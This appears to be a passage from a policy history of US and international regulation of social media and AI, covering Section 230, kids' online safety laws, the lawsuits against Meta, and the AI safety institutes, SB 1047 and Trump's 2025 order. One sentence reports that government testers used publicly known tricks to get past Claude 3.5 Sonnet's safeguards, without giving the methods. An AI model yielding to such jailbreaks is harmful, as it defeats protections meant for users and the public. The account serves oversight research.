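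FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* objects that the judges went well beyond the statute by reading a broad aim of promoting free speech into a provision meant to encourage screening. This is partly unfair, since Congress also praised an internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation" in the statute. But the ruling did weaken one reason to moderate, because a company that ignored a complaint now risked no more than one that acted on it. Defenders such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, rely on the principle that people are responsible for their own statements (set out briefly in EFF's *Section 230*, 2025). That principle did not help Zeran because he never found out who wrote the posts, which he blamed on AOL's poor records.

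The judges ruled for AOL while assuming that everything Zeran alleged was true, so AOL never had to produce its records of how it handled complaints. Most courts followed the decision. For more than twenty years, Section 230 protected companies from damages and also kept evidence private, because many cases against websites ended before either side had to hand over documents.

### The 1997 framework and the age of thirteen

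The Clinton administration applied a similar philosophy to the whole internet economy. In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which urged governments to let the private sector lead and to encourage industry to regulate itself. Clinton directed federal agencies to follow its principles (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, described the framework as a government commitment not to act, according to the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding in *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

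This policy was defensible for a small industry whose future nobody could predict, and American internet companies flourished under it. But it left worried people with nowhere to take their concerns. The Atomic Energy Commission had at least employed safety advisers, whereas no federal agency was responsible for assessing whether a website was good for its users.

The framework made a partial exception for children, warning that "government action may be required" if industry did not protect their personal information. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, surveyed 212 children's websites. It found that 89 percent collected personal information from children and fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control over it. Congress responded to this failure of self-regulation within months, passing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that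 October.

The act requires a parent's consent before a site collects data from a child under thirteen. Ed Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote it, wanted it to cover users up to sixteen. He later said of the lower age, "I knew it was too young then", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In a 2024 Senate speech, Markey blamed the lower age on lobbyists, who had warned that limits on data would harm innovation. Civil-liberties groups had also objected to the higher age, because a teenager looking for information about contraception might not want to ask a parent.

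American law came to treat people online as adults from the age of thirteen. Ad Law Access' *Cracks in the Privacy Wall Between Kids and Teens* (2021) found no clear reason for choosing that age. The act covered general-purpose sites only if they actually knew that a user was under thirteen, so these sites had good reason not to find out. The Mercatus Center's *Protecting Children Online* points out that the large platforms banned younger children but did not check anyone's age. Markey cited an internal estimate that Instagram had four million users under thirteen in 2015. Bills to extend the law to teenagers "repeatedly died in committee", according to Inside Privacy.

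### Friendly years and a small regulator

Politicians of both parties wanted to be seen with Facebook. President Obama held a public meeting at its headquarters in April 2011, and three leading House Republicans, Eric Cantor, Kevin McCarthy and Paul Ryan, held one there that September. Facebook also hired people from both parties. Sheryl Sandberg, its second-in-command, had worked in the Treasury Department under President Clinton, and Joel Kaplan, who joined its Washington office in 2011, had worked for George W. Bush.

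Social media companies did face some oversight. In November 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public. It paid nothing, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. Facebook promised to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years for twenty years.

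Facebook chose and paid the assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. In 2017 the firm reported that the privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During that time, Facebook had learned that a researcher had passed data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The 2011 settlement was a form of absorption, though an unusual one, since it let the FTC fine Facebook for future violations. But the FTC had few people to detect them. As late as 2019, it had about forty full-time employees working on privacy and data security for the whole economy.

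### How both parties turned

Donald Trump's victory in 2016 ended the Democrats' affection for the platforms. Facebook estimated that posts from a Russian propaganda operation might have reached 126 million Americans. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people had installed the quiz, which also collected information about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. The consultancy had boasted that it could target voters by personality.

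The most frightening claims in both stories turned out to be weak. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found no measurable link between seeing the Russian accounts on Twitter and changes in attitudes or votes in 2016. Britain's data protection regulator concluded that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used common methods, and that some of the company's staff had doubted them. But Facebook had handled people's data carelessly, whether or not anyone had swung an election.

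In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the 2011 settlement, by far the largest privacy penalty it had imposed. The two Democratic commissioners dissented because the deal did not change Facebook's business model and shielded executives from claims over past conduct. Facebook's share price had risen when news of the fine leaked.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave politicians a subject they could agree on. She copied thousands of pages of the company's internal research, which the Wall Street Journal began to report in September 2021, and testified to a Senate subcommittee that October. The best-known finding was that 32 percent of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram, which Facebook owned, made them feel worse. This gave the company reason to investigate further, but it does not show how many girls Instagram had harmed, because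 it covers only girls who already felt bad and relies on their own opinions about the cause. Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram and soon afterwards renamed itself Meta.

### Why hostility produced so little federal law

In 2020 both Trump and Joe Biden called for the repeal of Section 230, but they wanted almost opposite results. Biden complained that Facebook left falsehoods up, while Republicans complained that the platforms took conservative posts down, and became angrier when the companies suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021. A rule that satisfied one side would often have given the other more to complain about. Senator Warner's office published a rewrite of Section 230 that would have removed the immunity for paid posts, but it failed, as did many other proposals.

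Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018, removing protection for sites that knowingly assisted sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its entire personal-ads section within days of the vote, the kind of overreaction Wilkinson had predicted. Congress also acted quickly in 2024 against TikTok's Chinese owner, mainly out of concern about a foreign government.

A general privacy law failed for a different reason. A House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it would have displaced parts of California's stricter law. Nancy Pelosi, a Californian who controlled the House schedule as speaker, objected and did not bring it to a vote.

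### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, after leading the hearing at which Haugen testified. Its main provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not contribute to certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety.

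Supporters say this regulates design, such as videos that play automatically, not speech. Opponents answer that a feed's effect on an eating disorder depends on what it shows, so a cautious company would remove lawful posts, including ones that help people recover. LGBT groups feared that conservative state attorneys general would use the duty against LGBT material. The sponsors left enforcement of the duty to the FTC, and several of those groups dropped their opposition. Some Republicans then worried about how an FTC led by Democrats would treat anti-abortion posts.

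The Senate passed the bill by 91 to 3 in July 2024. Wyden, by then a senator, voted against it. A House committee approved a weaker version that September, but Speaker Mike Johnson said he had concerns about free speech, and the House never voted on it. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying that year. In December it announced a $10 billion data centre in Louisiana, the home state of Johnson and of Steve Scalise, the majority leader. Critics found this suspicious, but nobody has shown that the investment changed either man's mind, and many civil-liberties lawyers shared the two men's objection. The evidence therefore falls well short of the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

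The sponsors tried again in 2025. The House eventually passed its own package on 29 June 2026, by 267 votes to 117, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, reported. It left out the duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) compared the two versions:

| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
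| What platforms must do | Meet a duty of care to prevent harm | Keep "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" |
| Harms | Include eating disorders, compulsive use, depression, anxiety | Violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling, financial deception |

The House list mostly covers things that are already crimes or that other laws restrict. It leaves out the harms that parents and Haugen had complained about, for which the evidence is also the most disputed. Fifteen children's and medical groups still supported the package, partly for its data protections. It would also let states pass stricter laws. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, preferred the House bill but thought both bills unconstitutional.

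Blumenthal had already called the House version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, feared the House version would help companies get lawsuits thrown out. On 5 August her committee approved the Senate bill unanimously, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a text. *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (Hagen, 2026) reported that campaigners were pressing for a vote that October, more than two years after the Senate first passed the bill almost unanimously.

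The Take It Down Act went through Congress in about four months. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The victims were easy to identify, few people defended the images, Meta, Google and TikTok supported the bill, and it did not threaten the way platforms hold people's attention. Yet it uses the method that Wilkinson rejected in 1997. A platform risks a penalty for leaving an image up but none for removing it, so civil-liberties groups expect platforms to remove lawful material in response to false complaints.

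### Lawsuits over design

State legislators acted before Congress did. California passed a law in 2022 requiring online services to consider children's interests in their design, New York restricted "addictive" feeds for minors in 2024, and several Republican states required a parent's consent for teenagers' accounts. NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued repeatedly, and federal judges blocked many of these laws, including California's, on free-speech grounds. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while NetChoice's challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

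Plaintiffs' lawyers found a way around Section 230 by arguing that the companies had built a defective product, regardless of what other people posted on it. In the first of these cases to reach a jury, a young woman known as KGM sued over harm that began in her childhood. Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters, which they said made the apps a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Snapchat and TikTok settled before the trial.

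On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded the plaintiff $6 million. Half was compensation, and the jury assigned 70 percent of that half to Meta and 30 percent to Google, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. That case relied on consumer-protection law, as Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) explains.

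Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that KGM was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). This is a serious argument, since an endless feed would not hold anyone for long without interesting content. But the companies decide how to present that content, and a casino could make the same argument about its games. The judge refused, and both companies appealed (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, July 2026). A higher court may still accept Meta's argument.

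The states had more success. After the 2021 disclosures, attorneys general of both parties investigated Meta together, and 29 states sued it in federal court in 2023. The trial began in Oakland in August 2026, and on 26 August Meta agreed to pay 47 states about $17 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta also agreed to set a default limit of two hours a day for users under eighteen that only a parent could lift, hide the number of likes from them, stop sending them notifications during school hours, and check ages more strictly. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal still needed a judge's approval when ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reported it. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement. A judge in New Mexico had recently ordered Meta to pay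 a further $567 million and change its apps.

The $17 billion settlement equals about 8.5 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or less than 1 percent a year over the ten years Meta has to pay. The restrictions matter more because they go further than anything in the House bill, but they bind only Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also avoided testifying in front of the jury, and the settlement left open how far Section 230 protects design.

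### Australia's ban

In 1998 the Clinton administration and Australia issued a joint statement in favour of "light touch" rules for online business. In November 2024 Australia passed one of the strictest social media laws in any democracy. The Labor government proposed it, the conservative opposition supported it, and Parliament approved it in about a week. Since 10 December 2025, ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under sixteen from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

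Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment. Its constitution does imply some protection for political communication, and opponents have challenged the law on that basis. Australian legislators also had less reason to protect the companies, because most of them were American.

The first result came in January 2026, when the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has roughly 2.5 million children aged eight to fifteen, so many must have had several accounts or abandoned old ones. The companies could therefore find large numbers of young users once they had to. But the count does not show how many children stayed away, and reporters soon found teenagers who had fooled the age checks. It also does not measure mental health, which the online safety regulator has asked researchers led by Stanford's Social Media Lab to study over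 at least two years.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that pay people to stop using social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) recruited about 1,700 American adults who used Facebook and paid a randomly chosen third of them $102 to deactivate it for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day. It also raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the other participants, enough to move the middle person in a ranking of 100 people up three or four places. Those who deactivated became less politically polarised but knew less about the news.

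Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) studied how students' mental health changed when whole colleges got Facebook. It opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare answers to a national health survey before and after it arrived, using colleges that did not yet have it to account for other trends. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. They estimated that the number of students with depression rose by two in every hundred, from about 25. But Facebook then had no phone app and, for most of the period, no feed, and the students were mostly eighteen or over. Comparing oneself with classmates probably explains the result better than addictive design does.

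Sceptics cite Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), who analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing (a correlation of about 0.06), similar to eating potatoes. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in 2020 that combining social media with television, and girls with boys, hid a stronger link among girls who used social media heavily. Neither correlation shows that social media causes unhappiness, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

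Newer studies have not settled the dispute. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children and found that when a child's use rose, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict heavier use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils aged eleven to fourteen in Greater Manchester and found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. In a much larger experiment published in 2025, Allcott's team had more than 35,000 people deactivate Facebook or Instagram for either one week or six before the 2020 election. The longer break improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram effect was clearest among women under 25.

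These average effects are small, but a minority could still suffer serious harm, and a small effect on tens of millions of people adds up. Experiments on individuals may also miss part of the problem, because someone who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American college students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for a month if everyone else stayed, but would on average have paid $28 for everyone at their college to leave together. That is an argument for a rule covering a whole age group, though the study measured students' preferences, not their health.

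None of the large experiments enrolled children under sixteen, the group Australia's law covers. The companies could have run such studies years ago. According to court filings made public in November 2025, Meta started a project in late 2019 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. It ended the project and did not publish the results. Meta replied that the study was flawed because participants who already believed Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it. This objection is reasonable and also applies to Allcott's experiments, but outsiders could assess it only because a lawsuit forced Meta to hand over the documents.

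## AI in 2023 and 2024: leadership and guardrails together

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing by playing a recording in which software imitated his voice reading words written by ChatGPT. Blumenthal, who was also sponsoring the Kids Online Safety Act, said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before the risks became real. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he calls the effort "very deeply and broadly bipartisan". Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

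Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the senators to regulate his industry. He wanted the government to make companies get a licence and pass tests before releasing powerful models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, and he wanted a new agency that could revoke the licence. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, also wanted a regulator, which he compared to the Food and Drug Administration. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself, the Associated Press (2023) reported. Senators from both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of an agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

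Some people suspected that Altman wanted a licensing requirement to keep out competitors. He did tell the senators to spare small companies and open-source projects. But that June, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law.

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held six AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about fifteen hours of testimony, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). In September 2023 the two senators published an outline for a licensing body, but it never came to a vote. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass a short bill denying AI companies Section 230 protection. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and his objection alone was enough to block it.

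### What governments did without new laws

President Biden and the British government did not wait for legislation.

| Measure | Who it covered | What it required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven AI companies at first | Test new models, share information about risks, protect models from theft, develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images | None of their own |
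| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters | Report to the Commerce Department, including the results of safety tests | Under the Defense Production Act, up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal |
| British and US AI safety institutes, November 2023 | Companies that agreed to take part | Give the institutes access to models for testing | None |

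The seven companies in the first row were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023)). Their promises about particular models applied only to future models more powerful than any already released. According to the text, the companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force (Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the promises a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" (CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)). The Federal Trade Commission might have punished a company for breaking a public promise,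 as it did with Facebook, but it never tried.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had disclosed. The sixteen that had signed by then earned on average about half the available points overall, but only 17 percent for protecting their models from theft. A company may do more than it discloses, especially about security, so these scores probably understate what some of them did.

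Biden's order of 30 October 2023 was compulsory but narrow, applying only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had used roughly 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. A company had to report its safety tests but did not need permission to release the model, however bad the results. Biden could hardly have gone further alone, since only Congress can create a licensing system. In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office. Any claim that both parties agreed about AI safety can therefore apply only to the period before that summer.

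The safety institutes came out of a summit that Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak had announced the British institute, which grew out of a £100 million task force, a few days earlier. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American one during the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards but has no regulatory role. Congress gave the American institute $10 million in March 2024.

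Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not let the British institute test models before release. But that August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested one model from each company. When the American institute tried publicly known tricks on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most got past the model's safeguards. Other companies' models had the same weakness. The institutes published this in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

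### The Senate roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate, wanted senators to learn about AI before writing laws on it. He and three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine private forums between September and December 2023. More than 150 people took part, according to the roadmap the four senators published in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group.

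The appendix lists 31 guests at the first forum. Sixteen came from technology companies, counting Bill Gates, and they included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. There were three union leaders, some civil-rights advocates and very few researchers. Hawley stayed away, complaining that the Senate was inviting monopolists to advise it behind closed doors.

People who feared the worst from AI were not crowded out, at least while the senators were still listening. The forum on risks in December included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both warned that people might lose control of advanced systems. It also included Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had worked on that danger for two decades. Sceptics at the forum included Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, and Martin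 Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The senators were most specific in the roadmap about money. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence as soon as possible. The figure came from a 2021 commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who attended two of the forums. Congress had ignored the commission's recommendation, according to The Washington Times (2024). The money would go to basic science, chips and robotics, among other things. The senators also wanted funding for the US AI Safety Institute but named no amount. The $32 billion was 3,200 times what Congress had given the institute that spring.

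On safety, the senators mostly delegated the work to committees. They asked the committees to work out when the government should require tests before an AI system is released, and to consider rules covering long-term risks. They also asked for a policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that can do most mental work as well as people can. The committees were to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then decide what to do. That order is sensible, but the senators set no deadline. They encouraged companies not to release systems that "cannot meet industry standards", without saying who should set the standards.

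The lawyers Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) observed in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the senators had not contemplated a comprehensive AI law. IAPP found few calls for explicit guardrails. In *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute treated the roadmap as progress but thought it showed how little agreement there was. Schumer answered on the Senate floor that Congress could not solve every problem and now had a foundation to build on, CIO Dive reported.

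He had a point, because no single committee was responsible for AI and the four senators could not write laws for all of them. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, tried to build on the foundation by proposing legislation in *Turning Vision into Action* (2024). But when that Congress ended in January 2025, it had passed neither a testing requirement nor the $32 billion. Congress had therefore not simply spent its time on promoting AI instead of on guardrails, since the most expensive proposal for promotion also failed.

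### The House task force

In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House appointed twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats to a task force on AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, led it. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, later told the news site NOTUS that there had been "a real bipartisan push to do something".

The task force published its report on 17 December 2024. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) quotes the report's own summary, which gives 66 findings and 89 recommendations in fifteen chapters, although NOTUS put the number of recommendations at 85. The task force wanted Congress to move in small steps and let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. The chapters covered subjects from farming to data centres, but none was devoted to catastrophic risk or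 loss of human control. The task force saw too little evidence to restrict open models, which anybody can download and alter, but it wanted the government to watch for signs that such models could help people make weapons.

The Bipartisan House Task Force on AI gave federal preemption of state AI laws its own chapter in its December 2024 report but did not take a side. It explained that Congress could set a minimum standard that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not, and that both have benefits and drawbacks. Its only recommendation on the subject was to study the AI rules that already applied in different industries.

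Business groups welcomed the House AI Task Force's findings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said they closely matched its own call for sector-specific rules. Alliance for the Future's *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech* called the findings on open models and small businesses excellent. Industry praise does not prove that the report is weak, but *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, also complained of broad generalities and of important details left for later.

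In Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024), Lieu defended the report as laying a foundation for both American leadership and "appropriate guardrails". All 24 members supported it, and a text that 24 politicians from two parties can support will usually leave out whatever divides them. The report also came too late for that Congress, which had only a few working days left, as NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* pointed out.

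### California's SB 1047

The most serious attempt at a binding law was SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as Biden's order. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, pay for a yearly outside audit and be able to shut their models down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

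Wiener weakened the bill during the summer of 2024. He had planned a new state department to oversee and enforce the rules, but a smaller board replaced it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The final version let the attorney general sue over a model that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It did not require a licence. OpenAI still opposed the bill, though it was less strict than what Altman had asked the Senate for fifteen months earlier. The company argued that such rules should come from the federal government, which was consistent with Altman's testimony, but by then Congress was clearly not about to pass any.

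Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign, which arose because the bill would in effect have set a national standard. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Musk, Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported it, as did the actors' union.

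Much of the opposition came from Wiener's own party. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones such as misinformation. Nancy Pelosi, who had defended California's privacy law against Congress in 2022, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Yet most Democrats in the legislature supported Wiener, and both chambers passed the bill by about three to one.

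Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024) began *SB 1047 Veto Message* by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anybody was using the model in a risky setting.

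The first objection is partly fair, since a model's cost is a crude guide to its danger. But that is a reason to regulate more models, which Newsom did not propose. The second objection does not apply to the harm Wiener had in mind, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whatever use its developer intended.

Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he pointed to the federal safety institute's work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns about this kind of argument, because opponents of regulation have often used demands for more evidence to delay rules until long after people needed them. Such demands are not always dishonest, but Newsom's veto let AI companies carry on as before, with no pause like the one biologists observed in 1974.

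The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which supported the bill, called the veto a setback in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) but promised to keep working on legislation. Senator Scott Wiener's office added that the debate had forced the major companies to be more specific about their precautions. California and New York passed narrower laws in 2025. It is hard to know how much of the opposition came from enthusiasm for the industry and how much from doubts about this bill. Still, the opponents included a governor and a former House speaker from the party more inclined to regulate, in a state whose economy depended on the companies.

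### How experts saw the industry's influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on seventeen interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts contacted worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In fifteen interviews, the experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy, for example by telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. Ordinary lobbying came up in thirteen interviews, the industry's influence on academics in ten, and its control over information in nine.

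The experts mostly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, the motive that Altman's critics suspected. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. They cite other researchers who found that the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them.

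Even so, most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They also named fourteen different goals for regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on which goals capture had undermined. The sample was small, and the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew. The study is therefore better evidence of what informed people worried about in early 2024 than of what the companies achieved.

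### What safety bodies could do by the end of 2024

At the end of 2024, no public body in Britain or the United States could block the release of a model on safety grounds. The European Union had passed a law with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, but their duties would not begin until August 2025. In the United States, officials of both parties had accepted that advanced AI might be dangerous, then left the matter to voluntary promises, reports and institutes that needed the companies' consent. The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a good example of this absorption. The institutes did competent work and published an awkward result, but they had no power over the release.

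The institutes were still of some use. By late 2024 the two governments had their own specialists who could examine a new model before its public release and publish what they found, which the reactor reviewers of 1956 had lacked. That was a starting point for regulation, because a regulator would have needed such people.

The US AI Safety Institute was vulnerable because no law established it. In 2024, committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills to establish it in law, as Congress had done for the reactor advisers in 1957, while members argued about whether it should have any regulatory powers. Neither bill passed, so the next administration could rename the institute and change its mission without Congress's approval.

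## AI in 2025 and early 2026: promotion first

On 23 January 2025, three days after repealing Biden's executive order on AI, President Trump signed a replacement. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rewrite whatever got in the way of that policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. The text refers to safety only where it cites the title of Biden's order.

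### Paris and Brussels

Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments on 11 February 2025 in Paris, at a summit in the series begun at Bletchley Park. According to The Journal, he said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He added that safety concerns would not disappear, but he wanted governments to focus on the opportunity. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which welcomed the speech, quotes his argument that restrictions would unfairly help the companies already in the lead. That was a reasonable worry, and Altman's critics had raised it about his licensing proposal in 2023. Vance also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

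The European Union later softened its own AI Act by delaying special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the final amendment moved the dates to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which was true, but it also presented the delay as help for European firms trying to compete.

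Europe's delay shows that the turn towards promotion extended beyond the United States and the Republican Party. The turn was milder in Europe, which postponed the duties without repealing them and, in the same amendment, banned apps that make fake nude images. It also kept the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had already taken effect.

### What the renamed institutes kept

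Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work "won't change". But the announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and it gained a new team to study criminal misuse.

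Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The fear of losing control of AI therefore remained after the institute changed its name, as it had after the Conservatives, who founded the institute, left government.

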